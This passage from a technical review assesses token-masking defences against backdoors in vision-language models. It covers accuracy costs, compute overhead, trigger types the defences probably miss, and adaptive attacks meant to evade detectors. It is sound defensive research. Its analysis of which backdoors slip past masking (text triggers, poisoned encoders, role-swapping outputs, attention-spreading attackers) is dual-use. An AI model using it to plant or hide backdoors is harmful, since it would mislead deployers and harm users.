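In another experiment, Liu, Qiu and colleagues used questions about whether an image contained a particular word. Each word took up between 0.005% and 0.12% of the image. When they removed only the tokens covering the annotated word, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 0.798 to 0.769. Restoring a quarter of the removed region recovered 62% of the loss, while restoring the same number of random tokens recovered at most 10%. So a few tokens can account for most of the lost accuracy, and knowing that a defence masks a fixed percentage of tokens doesn't show whether it masks those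 few.

Pruning also usually shortens the sequence, and the model may renumber the remaining tokens, whereas masking leaves every position in place. In a test on LLaVA that kept the same tokens, switching between the original and new position numbers changed 279 of 1,000 answers. The exact losses from pruning may therefore not carry over to masking.

PurMM and CleanSight have no published results on documents, and none of the three defences has separate scores for counting or medical images. Masking could reduce accuracy on both tasks. If an image shows five birds on a wire and the defence hides one, the model may well count four. A small lesion in a scan, like a local trigger, occupies a few tokens and may determine the whole answer. A defence that masks tokens with unusual attention or influence could hide the lesion, and the model could then report a healthy scan. These are untested predictions,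 but a hospital would need to check them before using such a defence.

### How much of the score depends on the image?

Masking can't hurt answers that don't depend on the image, so a benchmark full of such questions understates how much masking reduces accuracy. MMMU may be such a benchmark. With 90% of the visual tokens removed by SparseVLM, Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 50.00, compared with 51.67 for the full image. Either the remaining 10% of tokens were enough or the model could answer many of the questions from the text alone. Testing the model on MMMU without any images would distinguish these explanations, but neither Kang and colleagues nor Wan and colleagues report this control.

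Liu, Qiu and colleagues ran a similar control on their word test, where half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no". They replaced each image with a plain grey one of the same size. Accuracy fell from 0.783 to 0.502 on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.625 to 0.503 on LLaVA, about what guessing would give. On InternVL3.5-8B it fell only from 0.646 to 0.618. The "no" questions used real words with a letter changed or missing, so the odd spelling may have revealed some answers without the image. A defender who masked InternVL's entire image in this test would measure little loss in accuracy, even though the model was getting no information from it.

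DiSP has results on more benchmarks, but they don't measure how much masking lowers scores, because they come from models that were fine-tuned on the rewritten answers and see the whole image at test time. Wan and colleagues tested LLaDA-V on six benchmarks, including AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and the average score changed by −0.12 to +0.25 points compared with the backdoored models.

The scores are weak evidence even of the quality of the answers the model wrote under the masks. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues rewrote the training answers with random masking or no masking. Clean performance on MMMU again varied by less than 2% after fine-tuning, although the backdoor remained. The fine-tuning was brief and changed only the projector, so it may have had little effect on general ability.

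### Computing time and access to the model

Computing DiSP's gradients requires one forward pass per image, plus one backward pass per random probe. In its intended use, DiSP does this once per training example, and the repaired model later runs at normal speed.

A company that used only the masking step would have to do this extra computation on every request. A backward pass that computes gradients only for the inputs takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass. With eight probes, a number chosen only for illustration, DiSP would add about nine passes to the 32 that LLaDA-V used to write an answer in the attack tests, or 28% more computation. DiSP would also need memory to store intermediate results for the backward pass, and software for serving models often supports only forward passes.

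PurMM generates the answer twice, so it takes about twice as long on every input. A service that normally shows the answer as the model writes it would have to hold back the first version and start again. Jiang and colleagues say PurMM is still much faster than defences that regenerate the image with a diffusion model.

It also needs the attention weights from every layer. LLaVA has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so an input of 630 tokens produces 32 × 32 × 630², or about 406 million weights, which take up 0.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. With 2,880 visual tokens, as in LLaVA-NeXT, the weights take up nearly 18 gigabytes. Averaging over the heads in each layer as the model runs would avoid most of this storage. But common fast implementations of attention never produce the full table of weights, so a defender would have to modify one or use a slower implementation.

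CleanSight should add much less overhead. It needs only the attention from the latest position in three layers, about 60,000 weights for an input of this length, and it applies the mask during the same run. The defender still needs to read these weights and change attention in the later layers, so customers who can reach the model only through an ordinary API can't use it.

These defences gain little of the speed that makes pruning attractive, because pruning saves time by shortening the sequence and masked tokens stay in it. CleanSight could drop them from the later layers, but only on the few inputs it flags. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B took 364 milliseconds to produce its first output token with the full image and 256 milliseconds after FastV removed 80% of the visual tokens. Pruning doesn't always save time, though. ZOO-Prune, another method in the same comparison, took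 402 milliseconds because choosing which tokens to remove took more time than removing them saved.

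## Which triggers is masking likely to miss?

Masking gives the user a correct answer to a triggered input only if three conditions hold:

- The trigger's signal reaches the language model only through tokens that the defence can hide.
- The defence's selection rule finds enough of those tokens.
- The model can still do its task without them.

Masking suits triggers such as a small patch in a photograph, which usually occupies a few visual tokens, attracts attention and contains nothing the user asked about. Masking has no effect on the attack if the trigger bypasses the visual tokens or the selection rule overlooks it. If the task depends on the masked tokens, the attacker's output may disappear, but the model is still likely to answer wrongly.

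For attacks whose output scores zero, such as refusals, a simple formula separates these failures:

score on triggered inputs = f × r

Here f is the share of triggered inputs on which the defence stops the attack, and r is the model's average score on those inputs with the tokens hidden.

Some of the verdicts below come from experiments with masking. The others are predictions from how the attack and the defence work.

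### Triggers that cover the whole image

CleanSight reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of blended, warped and image-specific triggers to almost zero with masking alone, even though these triggers are global and no small set of tokens contains them.

One reason may be that a trigger can cover every pixel and still act mainly through some of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues' attention maps for a global trigger peak in particular regions of the image. Training rewards the model for recognising the trigger, and the model may be able to do that from the boldest part of a blended cartoon.

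Blended triggers may be harder to mask, however. *BackdoorVLM* reports that attention spreads more widely on blended images, and infers that part of the pattern may be enough to activate the backdoor. If any fragment is enough, a defence has to hide nearly all of them. CleanSight may do this at its low threshold, but only after the question's tokens could already have taken in information from the image.

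PurMM is less likely to stop global triggers than the small local ones Jiang and colleagues designed it for. Their main experiments include no global triggers. If a trigger pattern is blended into the whole image, each token that PurMM leaves visible may carry part of it, so the attack will probably survive. This prediction could be wrong if PurMM's clusters are very large.

Global triggers seem to be more effective than local ones when little of the training data is poisoned. In *BackdoorVLM*, when about 1% of the training data carried the trigger, a blended image (a global trigger) made Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuse 64.3% of the time, while a small patch (a local trigger) did so only 5.2% of the time. The gap was even larger for LLaVA. Jiang and colleagues focus on local triggers, which they say are more direct and effective, but an attacker who can poison only a few examples has a good reason to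 choose a global trigger, which PurMM doesn't address.

Wan and colleagues tested DiSP on four kinds of trigger in LLaDA-V. ASR and MMMU figures are percentages. Each ASR comes from 200 triggered images, so 0.50% is one image.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | MMMU before | MMMU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patch | 92.50 | 0.50 | 49.56 | 49.22 |
| Patch of random noise | 98.50 | 0.00 | 47.44 | 46.67 |
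| Patches in all four corners | 95.00 | 0.00 | 48.67 | 48.89 |
| Blended image | 93.00 | 0.50 | 48.11 | 47.78 |

These results come from masking followed by fine-tuning. While the backdoored model rewrote its training answers, 70% of the visual tokens in each blended image remained unmasked.

Wan and colleagues report how often masking alone worked by attack target, not by trigger type, so its success rate against the blended trigger is unknown. If it worked on 70% of the 200 poisoned training examples, for instance, the new training set would contain 140 triggered images with normal answers and 60 with the attacker's string. Fine-tuning on this mixture might remove almost all of the backdoor or leave much of it in place. The 0.50% is therefore good evidence that DiSP as a whole can stop a blended trigger, but weak evidence that masking a third of the tokens can.

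In the ImgTrojan attack, the attacker's entire picture is the trigger. In *BackdoorVLM*, the attack made LLaVA follow harmful instructions 99.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 100% of the time, at a poisoning rate of about 1%. Masking the whole picture should disable the trigger, provided the defence flags the input as suspicious. Losing the image may do no harm here, since it serves only as the trigger and the model should refuse the text request.

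### Logos

A logo is a local trigger, but it can look like a normal part of the scene. Jiang and colleagues ran PurMM on LLaVA and compared three local triggers on ScienceQA. The last column, calculated from their figures, counts every successful attack as a wrong answer.

| Trigger | ASR (%) | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy on triggered images (%) | Accuracy where the attack failed (%) |
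|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.84 | 84.63 | 83.94 | 84.7 |
| "Pixel" | 0.45 | 79.51 | 83.98 | 84.4 |
| Logo | 5.80 | 78.08 | 79.92 | 84.8 |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that triggers that fit the image's content evade detection better. The last column supports this. Once PurMM stops the attack, the model answers about equally well for all three triggers, with r near 85%, but f falls from about 99% for the patch to 94% for the logo. The lower accuracy on images with a logo comes almost entirely from attacks that PurMM failed to stop.

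The low score on clean images, 78.08%, has a different cause, because those images contain no logo to hide. Fine-tuning can't fully explain it, because with PurMM running, the same model scored 1.8 points higher on images with the logo than on images without it. The gap for the "pixel" trigger was 4.5 points. If the test questions were the same, PurMM probably lowers the score more when there is no trigger, because it still masks tokens. Alternatively, these models may sometimes refuse on clean images.

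### Real objects in the scene

Triggers that are ordinary objects are a harder case for masking. The main experiments on PurMM, CleanSight and DiSP include no trigger like the red traffic light that makes a driving model output "accelerate", so what follows is prediction.

Suppose the user asks whether the car should stop. The correct answer and the backdoor both depend on the light being red. PurMM would remove the light's tokens before the first layer, so the language model would get little or no information about the light. If the road is otherwise clear, the model may well advise driving on, which is the answer the attacker wanted, even though the backdoor would be inactive.

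Starting the masking at a later layer doesn't clearly help. By layer 12, the question's tokens may already contain the information that the light is red. That could let the model answer correctly after CleanSight blocks the image, but it could also activate the backdoor. Masking can remove a black square while leaving the rest of the scene, but it can't let the model use the light's color to answer the question while preventing that color from activating the backdoor.

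Masking an object should harm the answer less when the object is unrelated to the question. If the user asks for the name on a shop sign, hiding a traffic light in the background has little effect on the answer. The object's size also matters, since masking an object that fills half the picture removes half the image tokens.

Selection is also harder when the trigger is a real object. A model should pay attention to a traffic light when someone asks about driving, so high attention is weak evidence of an attack. CleanSight's 200 clean examples may also contain the trigger. Normally only about two of them exceed its detection threshold. If four show a red light and have the four highest distances, the threshold falls in the middle of those four. The detector would then miss roughly half of later triggered inputs with similar distances. The four examples would also increase the measured variation,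 which would make every abnormal input look less unusual.

### Triggers in the question

Masking visual tokens can't remove a trigger word in the question, because the word is in the text tokens. Masking might still weaken the trigger's effect, which experiments could test.

This is a large gap, because text triggers are the most reliable kind. *BackdoorVLM* covers five attacker goals: refusing, adding text to an answer, following harmful instructions, replacing one concept with another, and describing a different picture of the attacker's choice. With about 1% poisoning, text triggers succeeded 97.6% to 100% of the time on four of these goals in both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. They were less reliable at replacing concepts, succeeding 18.2% to 77.5% of the time.

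CleanSight might still detect a trigger word that attracts attention, because the word would make the ratio of visual to text attention unusually low, which can also set off the detector. But the method would then hide visual tokens and leave the trigger word in place, so the user would get the attacker's output and the model would have less of the image to work with. The detector would be more useful here if it stopped the request.

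A defender could also mask words in the question. DiSP's saliency formula could score text tokens the same way it scores visual tokens, and diffusion language models already have a mask embedding for text. But questions are far less redundant than images. Masking 30% of a ten-token question removes three tokens, and one of them may be a word the question depends on, such as "animal" in "What animal is this?"

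### Triggers that combine an image and a text

Some attackers train a model on images with a visual trigger and questions with a text trigger. Removing the visual trigger should stop the attack if the backdoor needs both, but masking the image won't stop it if the text trigger is enough by itself.

Backdoors trained on such pairs mostly behave in the second way. *BackdoorVLM* tested each half separately after training, and the table gives the ASR (%) for a selection of attacks. The text-only column approximates the ASR that would remain if a defence removed the visual trigger perfectly, although the rest of the image was fully visible in those tests.

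| Attack and goal | Model | Both halves | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets-MM, refusal | LLaVA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| MABA*, replaced concept | LLaVA | 62.5 | 47.7 | 8.3 |
| Dual-Key, replaced concept | LLaVA | 36.4 | 22.6 | 9.7 |
| Dual-Key, replaced concept | Qwen2.5-VL | 26.5 | 14.5 | 11.2 |

Across all the attacks and goals the researchers tested this way, the text half of the trigger alone achieved at least 55% of the attack success rate (ASR) of both halves together, and usually more than 90%. They also report that the imbalance persists under longer training. Masking can defend against a trigger that needs both halves, but attackers seem to have trouble producing one.

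An attacker might also use an image to activate a backdoor that responds to text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this backdoor infection in *Under the Skin*. It is possible because the language model receives words and image patches as the same kind of vector. In their example, the word "OpenAI" makes a backdoored model answer "Stupid". A small change to a photograph can produce a visual token close to that word's vector, and the model then gives the same answer even though the question is harmless. The attacker needs to know the model's weights, the original trigger and its effect, but doesn't change the weights.

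Wang and colleagues report this effect in LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma models. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, using the image increased the attack success rate by up to 330% compared with the original route.

Masking is more likely to work against the altered photograph than against the original trigger word, because the photograph carries the signal in visual tokens. It is hard to predict whether a selection rule would find those tokens. They may attract unusual attention if they act like a trigger word, but attention stealing was measured in backdoors learned from images, and this one was learned from text. Even perfect masking of visual tokens would not stop an attacker who can also write the question, since they could use the trigger word itself.

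### Backdoors in the vision encoder

Zhang and colleagues assume the vision encoder is untouched, which a defender can't verify without an official copy. The encoder is also an effective place for a backdoor. In *BackdoorVLM*, training only LLaVA's encoder, with a patch trigger and 5% poisoning, made the model refuse on 99.8% of triggered inputs and follow harmful instructions on 97.1%.

A corrupted encoder can cause a failure that no choice of tokens repairs. Let v_i(x) be the vector that the encoder computes for position i of an image x. With a clean encoder, adding a small patch to x mainly changes the vectors at and near the patch. A poisoned encoder could instead learn to produce

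v_i(x with trigger) ≈ v_i(y) for every position i

where y is a picture that the attacker chose. If x shows a dog and y shows a boat, all 576 visual tokens describe a boat. Hiding the four tokens under the patch leaves 572 that describe a boat, and hiding 30% of them leaves 404. Hiding all of them leaves no picture. The information about the dog was lost before the language model received any tokens.

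The selection rule also has little evidence of an attack, because the language model is processing what appears to be an ordinary picture of a boat and its attention may be entirely normal. The language model doesn't need a backdoor of its own for the attack to work. CleanSight would probably not flag the input, and PurMM and DiSP would hide parts of the boat.

In *BackdoorVLM*, training the encoder alone made the model describe the attacker's picture in 85.6% of cases, compared with 59.5% for training the language model and projector. BadVision, an attack designed for the encoder, reached 52.7% in the same comparison. These figures show that an attacker can make a model misread a whole picture, but not that every token was corrupted equally. The researchers tested no defences, so it is a prediction that masking would fail here.

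Other encoder backdoors may be easier to stop. To cause a refusal, the encoder only needs to produce some vectors that lead the unchanged language model to refuse, and it doesn't need to hide the dog. If these vectors are concentrated near the patch and attract attention, masking could work as it does against a poisoned projector. If the encoder spreads them across the image, masking is as difficult as it is against a global trigger, and perhaps more so, because training can make the signal strong everywhere.

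### Answers that are only slightly wrong

Most tests of masking use an attack that makes the model output a fixed phrase. A subtler output could shift attention less and make the trigger harder to find, even if the trigger is a simple patch.

The best evidence on subtle outputs comes from the attack that makes LLaDA-V call a dog a boat. As described earlier, DiSP's masks alone sharply reduced this attack's ASR on the training images. Wan and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning, the ASR had fallen from 94.50% to 0.50% on LLaDA-V and from 90.00% to 1.00% on LaViDa. Masking can therefore work against a backdoor that changes only one concept in an answer. But DiSP selects tokens by their effect on the answer, so this is weak evidence about methods that use attention. The evidence is also limited to an attack that makes the same replacement every time.

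*TokenSwap* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that swaps the roles of objects in the model's answer instead of inserting a fixed phrase. When the trigger is present, the model still names the right objects, but "a man rides a horse" might become "a horse rides a man". The altered words differ from image to image. The researchers observed that fixed phrases make a backdoored model unusually confident, which a simple check on its word probabilities can detect, while the swapped answers evade this check.

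A swap should also change attention less. The model still has to look at the man and the horse to name them. Zhang, Tao and colleagues argue mathematically that, because the swapped caption contains the same words as the right one, producing it takes a much smaller change to the model than producing an unrelated phrase. The answer may also start normally, as it can with TrojVLM, which both CleanSight and PurMM handled less well in later tests, and a swap preserves even more of the normal answer than TrojVLM does.

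These arguments support the same conclusion, but only by analogy. Two researchers worked on both *TokenSwap* and CleanSight, but CleanSight's published experiments don't include the TokenSwap attack. TokenSwap's default trigger is a patch, so masking the right tokens should restore the normal answer.

It would also be harder to tell whether masking had worked. Searching for a fixed phrase can't detect a swap, so Zhang, Tao and colleagues use another language model as a judge. Masking itself may cause similar mistakes. Encoders such as CLIP represent relations between objects weakly, so hiding part of the man or the horse could make a clean model confuse who is riding whom. An evaluation would need to measure how often this happens on masked images without a trigger.

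In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) present an attack that lets the attacker choose the model's output after training. The backdoored model describes a small second picture in the corner instead of the main picture. The attacker can disguise this second picture as faint noise or as a patch with no obvious meaning. Lin and colleagues report that the attack still works against several classical defences.

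Masking has some chance against this attack, because the caption describes a second picture in one corner and attention should be concentrated there, which is what PurMM looks for. CleanSight may have more trouble, since describing a picture is normal behaviour and total attention to the image may not rise much. The defence would also have to hide most of the corner, because half of the second picture may still be enough for a rough description, whereas a fixed trigger loses its effect once the model no longer recognises it.

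*Phantasia* (2026) presents another kind of backdoor that adapts to its context. The ASR of any such attack depends on how the evaluator decides whether an answer matches the attacker's aim, so figures from different studies will be harder to compare than those for attacks that produce a fixed phrase.

### Video, sound and several images

The main attack results for PurMM, CleanSight and DiSP come from still images and don't cover triggers in video or sound, or a trigger in one of several images. The likely problems with these triggers follow from how the methods select tokens.

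A video of eight frames, at 576 tokens each, has 4,608 visual tokens. At CleanSight's main threshold of 0.0001, a head that spreads its attention evenly across them would have to give the video 46% of its attention before every token exceeded the threshold, compared with 5.8% for a single image. The same setting could therefore hide far less of a video. If part of CleanSight's success comes from hiding most of the image, its results may not carry over to video. The defence would also have to find a patch that appears in every frame in eight places instead of one.

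When a prompt contains several images, their order matters because the tokens of later images can draw on a trigger in the first image for twelve layers before CleanSight blocks anything. PurMM avoids this, but its position filter would have to treat each image separately. Hiding tokens may also harm the answer more when the user asks for a comparison, because a small missing detail can look like a difference between the images.

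An audio trigger could be local, like a short click that affects a few moments of a recording, or global, like a faint hum that affects all of it. PurMM's 3 × 3 block of neighbours doesn't apply to audio, though a defender could use neighbouring moments instead. Wang and colleagues define backdoor infection for any pair of input types, but their evaluation uses text and images. Success against image triggers is not enough evidence to be confident that masking would work against audio triggers.

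### Models that also generate images

Some newer models generate text and images as one sequence of tokens. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two of them. When a request contains a common word such as "cool", the model adds a logo or political symbol to the image it generates. The image then becomes part of the model's context and leads it to write matching text, such as praise for the brand.

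The attack worked in 55% of generations on a model called Liquid when the attacker had access to the model. When Braun and colleagues only poisoned the training data, the success rate averaged 63.1% on Janus-Pro. They report that altering 1% of the training samples is enough to link the word to both outputs.

Masking the input image can't stop this attack when there is no input image. A defender could hide the generated image's tokens while the model writes its text. That might prevent the praise, but the user would already have the image with the logo, and the model would be writing about an image without access to all of its tokens. An input image that shows the attacker's symbol can also trigger the backdoor. Masking might then work as it does for logos, because the trigger is in visual tokens.

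Braun and colleagues' own defence is to train the model in both directions on overlapping pairs of images and texts, which they say greatly reduces attack success and preserves general performance.

### Verdicts by type of trigger

"Tested" refers to experiments with masking. Confidence refers to the verdict in the second column and doesn't account for attackers who train against the defence.

| Trigger or backdoor | Reach of masking | Evidence | Confidence |
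|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a fixed reply | Usually stops the attack | Tested with masking alone (PurMM, CleanSight) | High on LLaVA, lower on InternVL |
| Logo | Usually stops the attack, with more misses than for a patch | Tested with masking alone (PurMM, one dataset) | Medium |
| Blended, warped or image-specific pattern | CleanSight stops nearly all attacks | Tested with masking alone | Fairly high |
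| Blended pattern | DiSP nearly removes the backdoor | Tested only with fine-tuning | Medium |
| Any global pattern, with PurMM | Probably misses many attacks | Predicted | Medium |
| Object that the user asks about | Removes the answer along with the trigger | Predicted | Fairly high |
| Word or phrase in the question | None | Predicted from the design | High |
| Image and text, both necessary | Should stop the attack if it finds the visual half | Predicted | Medium |
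| Image and text, text sufficient | Little or none | Predicted from tests of each half without a defence | High |
| Text backdoor activated through an image | May block the image route, but not the word | Predicted | Low for the image, high for the word |
| Encoder that replaces the whole picture | None, because no correct visual information remains | Predicted | High |
| Encoder that adds a local signal | May stop the attack | Predicted | Low |
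| One concept replaced by another | DiSP's masks stop most attacks | Tested with masking alone on training images, and with fine-tuning | Medium |
| Exchanged roles in a caption | Attention-based methods probably miss some attacks | Predicted from results on TrojVLM | Low to medium |
| Second picture that determines the caption | May stop the attack if it hides most of that picture | Predicted | Low |
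| Video, sound or several images | Unknown, and the settings would need to change | Predicted | Low |
| Word that alters a generated image | Doesn't protect the image | Predicted from the design | High |

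## Does masking hold when the attacker expects it?

In the attacks described so far, training mostly rewarded the model for giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present and the right answer when it was absent. Neither goal concerns attention, but most of these backdoors still drew attention to the trigger, probably because that was an easy way to learn the task. PurMM and CleanSight both look for this side effect. The low attack success rates (ASR) against these defenses show how often it appears when the attacker doesn't try to prevent it.

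An adaptive attacker knows the defence and trains the backdoor to survive it. This attacker has a third goal of keeping the by-product small. A dishonest fine-tuning service controls the whole training procedure, so it can also train the model to keep its internals looking normal. Someone who only poisons a dataset can't do that, but can still choose how many triggers to use and where to put them.

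Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found almost no tests against an attacker who knew the defence. When they re-tested a selection of defences on image classifiers, several did much worse than their published results. The re-tests used harder data and five existing attacks, so the drop may have little to do with attackers who tailor a backdoor to one defence.

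A closer precedent is research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly at test time to make an ordinary model err. Many published defences against them looked strong until other researchers designed attacks for each one. Someone making an adversarial example can keep adjusting it until it gets past the defence, whereas a backdoor attacker must usually finish training before the deployer chooses any settings. But the backdoor attacker also shapes the model, including the internal signals that the defence uses.

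The PurMM and CleanSight papers both include adaptive tests, which puts them ahead of most of the field.

### Three attackers against CleanSight

Zhang and colleagues modified three ordinary backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B to evade the defence and tested them on VQAv2. One attacker tried to keep the ratio of visual to text attention at its normal level. Another also tried to keep the detector's distance score in the normal range. The third tried to spread attention evenly over the image so that the masking step would find no peaks. The table gives the ASR in per cent before and after the defence, with the share of triggered inputs that CleanSight flagged in brackets.

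| Attacker's aim | Patch | Blended image | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal attention ratio | 100 → 0 (100) | 99.6 → 0 (100) | 98.4 → 7.4 (93) |
| Normal detector score | 88.4 → 0 (95) | 98.8 → 0 (100) | 52.7 → 4.2 (92) |
| Even attention over the image | 89.4 → 0 (100) | 97.6 → 0 (100) | 100 → 0 (100) |

With CleanSight applied, no attack succeeded on more than 7.4% of triggered inputs. Some attacks were weaker to begin with, most clearly ISSBA with a normal detector score, which succeeded only 52.7% of the time without the defence and 4.2% with it. CleanSight stopped roughly 92% of working attacks both in this case and in the 7.4% case, so ISSBA's lower final rate reflects the weaker attack.

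Masking probably stopped the attack whenever CleanSight applied it, so the attacks that still succeeded were ones the detector missed. In the 7.4% case, CleanSight missed about 7% of the triggered inputs, and nearly all of these must have produced the attacker's phrase. In the 4.2% case, it missed about 8%. If the backdoor worked on those as often as on any other input, the ASR would be 0.08 × 52.7% = 4.2%, which matches the reported figure.

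CleanSight masks tokens only in inputs that its detector flags, so an attacker needs to defeat only the detector. The attack that spread attention evenly targeted the masking step instead, and CleanSight still flagged every triggered input. Zhang and colleagues report no attack that targeted both steps together.

### Must a backdoor redirect attention?

From these results, Zhang and colleagues draw the much broader conclusion that a backdoor has to redirect attention to the trigger to work, and that an attacker can't fully hide this redirection without destroying the backdoor. If that were true, CleanSight would have a lasting advantage over any attacker.

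With the patch and a normal detector score, CleanSight missed 5% of triggered inputs, yet the final attack success rate was zero. If the backdoor had worked on the missed inputs at its usual rate, about 4.4% of attacks would have succeeded. Apparently, the backdoor had failed anyway on the inputs that escaped detection.

The ISSBA results point the other way. The backdoor worked on the inputs the detector missed about as often as on the rest, so on those images it escaped detection and still produced the attacker's phrase. The missed inputs are few, only 19 images (7.4%) if this test used 256, as the main experiments probably did. They are still evidence against the claim that the backdoor can't work without shifting attention, unless attention shifted in a way this detector overlooked.

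Zhang and colleagues also see a trade-off, in which hiding weakens the attack. But in six of the nine tests, the undefended ASR stayed at 97.6% or higher, close to what the same triggers achieved in ordinary training. In three of those six, the attacker tried to evade the detector and failed, while losing almost no attack success. Evasion may be impossible, or the attacker may have put too little weight on it, since the evasion goal seems to have had little effect on either attack success or detection. Repeating the test with increasing weight on that goal would separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report only one result per setting.

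No mathematical argument fills the gap. A trigger token's contribution to another position is its attention weight times the information it carries, so a token with a small weight can still have a large effect. A proof that attention must shift would also have to limit the size of that information, which the paper doesn't do.

TrojVLM, which may shift attention only mildly, is another reason to doubt that masking holds. It predates CleanSight and so was not designed to evade it, yet in the later comparison by Yang and colleagues it still succeeded 11.7% of the time under CleanSight, more often than any of the three adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues built those attacks on the patch, the blended image and ISSBA, all of which replace the whole answer. They did not build one on TrojVLM.

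More recently, Zhang, Huang and colleagues reported a backdoor whose triggered inputs CleanSight's detector can barely distinguish from clean ones. The detector's AUROC was about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. This result covers only the detector, so it doesn't show how well the masking step or PurMM would work against this backdoor.

The three tests support a narrower conclusion than the claim. They show only that three ways of hiding a trigger mostly failed on one model and one dataset, with each method tried at one strength on three triggers.

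### Precise detection or heavy masking?

CleanSight stopped every attack even when the attacker spread attention evenly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to traces of attention that remained on the trigger.

The paper doesn't report how even the attention became, and its broader conclusion is unsupported either way. If the attention stayed uneven, the attacker failed to even it out, and the test shows little about an attacker who succeeds. If it became nearly even, the backdoor worked without strong peaks on 89.4% to 100% of undefended inputs, which contradicts the claim that it needs them.

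The low threshold described earlier could be a simpler explanation for the result. CleanSight may hide the whole image when attention is even, so it would hide more of the image as the attacker got better at evening out attention.

The low threshold could be a strength, because an attacker who has to keep the trigger below it in all 32 heads has very little room. But a backdoor might still work if it can take effect by layer 12, before the masking starts. None of the three attackers tried this.

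Heavy masking would also make the answers worse. Recovery performance held up at very low thresholds on standard backdoors, but attention has clear peaks in those cases, so more of the image may stay visible. For the adaptive attacks, Zhang and colleagues report only false-alarm rates of 0% to 8%, without clean or recovery performance, so it is unclear whether users would have received correct answers or guesses.

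Repeating the test at the recommended threshold of 0.001 would help, because evenly spread attention is much less likely to cause the whole image to be masked at that setting. Running the control suggested earlier, which hides every visual token after layer 12, against this attacker would also help. If the control matched CleanSight's ASR and recovery performance, precise token selection would have contributed nothing.

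### More triggers against PurMM

Jiang and colleagues tried to weaken PurMM's signal by putting several triggers in one image, so that each would attract less attention. They tested this on LLaVA with ScienceQA. All figures are percentages measured with PurMM running.

| Triggers in the image | ASR | Clean performance | Recovery performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.84 | 84.63 | 83.94 |
| Two, placed symmetrically | 2.93 | 80.12 | 82.00 |
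| Three, placed at random | 3.57 | 80.96 | 82.70 |

Unlike the CleanSight tests, these measure recovery performance, which stayed high. If every successful attack counts as a wrong answer, accuracy on the remaining triggered questions was between 84% and 86% in all three rows. Clean performance was about four points lower in the models with several triggers. The main text doesn't give their scores without PurMM, so the fine-tuning may have caused some of the difference.

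Adding triggers would probably have raised ASR even if spreading them out did nothing to hide them. Suppose PurMM misses each trigger 0.84% of the time, independently of the others, and one missed trigger is enough for the attack to succeed. ASR would then be 1.7% with two triggers and 2.5% with three. The measured rates are about a percentage point higher, which could be a small effect of dispersed attention or a difference between training runs.

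Jiang and colleagues conclude that evading PurMM by dispersing attention is infeasible, but two or three small triggers hardly disperse it. In the earlier example, four trigger tokens share 0.40 of a head's attention and the other 572 share 0.10, so each trigger token gets 572 times as much as an ordinary one. With three triggers, 12 tokens would share the 0.40, and each would still get about 188 times as much. A clustering method should easily separate the two groups. A trigger would have to cover much of the image to bring the attention on each of its tokens close to that on an ordinary one, and PurMM's published tests include no global triggers.

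These attackers changed the images but not the training objective, so they also never trained the model to keep its attention normal. That is a fair test against someone who can only poison data, but not against a dishonest fine-tuning service, which can also change the objective. PurMM might do well against this stronger attacker because it collects suspicious tokens from every layer, so a backdoor would have to look normal in all of them. It might also do badly because it averages over attention heads and could miss a shift confined to a few. Jiang and colleagues leave more sophisticated adaptive attacks to future work, and their evidence supports leaving the question open more than it supports calling such attacks "infeasible."

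### What would a convincing test contain?

The people who designed each defence also designed the attacks on it. They know the method well but have little reason to spend months breaking it. An independent group that gets credit for a successful attack would search harder for weaknesses. The defender should publish the code and fix every setting beforehand, and the attackers should be free to choose the trigger, the output and the training method.

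The tests should also cover several attack budgets. For a dishonest service, they should vary how heavily the attacker weights evasion in training, how much training data carries the trigger, and which parts of the model the attacker may change. The choice of parts matters for CleanSight, which stopped slightly fewer patch attacks when the attacker used LoRA instead of tuning only the projector.

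Yang and colleagues tested their defence, which repairs a model's weights, against an attacker who tried to make the backdoor's changes to the weights resemble those of benign fine-tuning. They increased the pressure towards this resemblance step by step. Up to a certain level, the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time without the defence and never with it. Above that level, it mostly stopped working even without the defence, with an ASR of at most 5.5%. Testing a range of levels gives much better evidence of a trade-off between hiding the backdoor and keeping it working than a single setting could, although the test covers only one patch attack on one dataset. The defender also switched to a stricter threshold for this test, which is hard to justify in practice unless that threshold is the default.

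Evaluations should report the undefended ASR beside each result, because a low ASR under masking is weak evidence for the defence if the backdoor barely works without it. They should also measure how far the attacker achieved the evasion goal, using the detector's scores or the actual spread of attention, for example. Several training runs per setting would show whether a result like ISSBA's 52.7% is typical.

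Evaluators should measure clean performance and recovery performance on the same models and with the same settings as the ASR, because otherwise a defence could pass by hiding nearly everything. They should also compare the model's answers with and without masks on ordinary images, since Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that discarding visual tokens for speed can expose a failure that doesn't appear with the full image. Defensive masks hide different tokens, so the same problem may not arise, but a deployer who checks the model only on full images wouldn't find out.

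## Can masking take the place of repairing the model?

Masking leaves the backdoor in the weights, so it protects users only while it runs. Every server that hosts the model has to apply the defence, or at least its detector, to every query. If someone copies the checkpoint and runs it without the defence, the backdoor works again.

Repair changes the weights so that the trigger loses its effect. A repaired model runs at normal speed on ordinary software, and its copies are safe too if the repair worked. But a repair can fail or damage the model, and undoing it requires a saved copy of the original weights, whereas a defender can switch masking off at any time.

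DiSP combines the two by using masking to write the training data for a repair.

### Fine-tuning on answers written under masks

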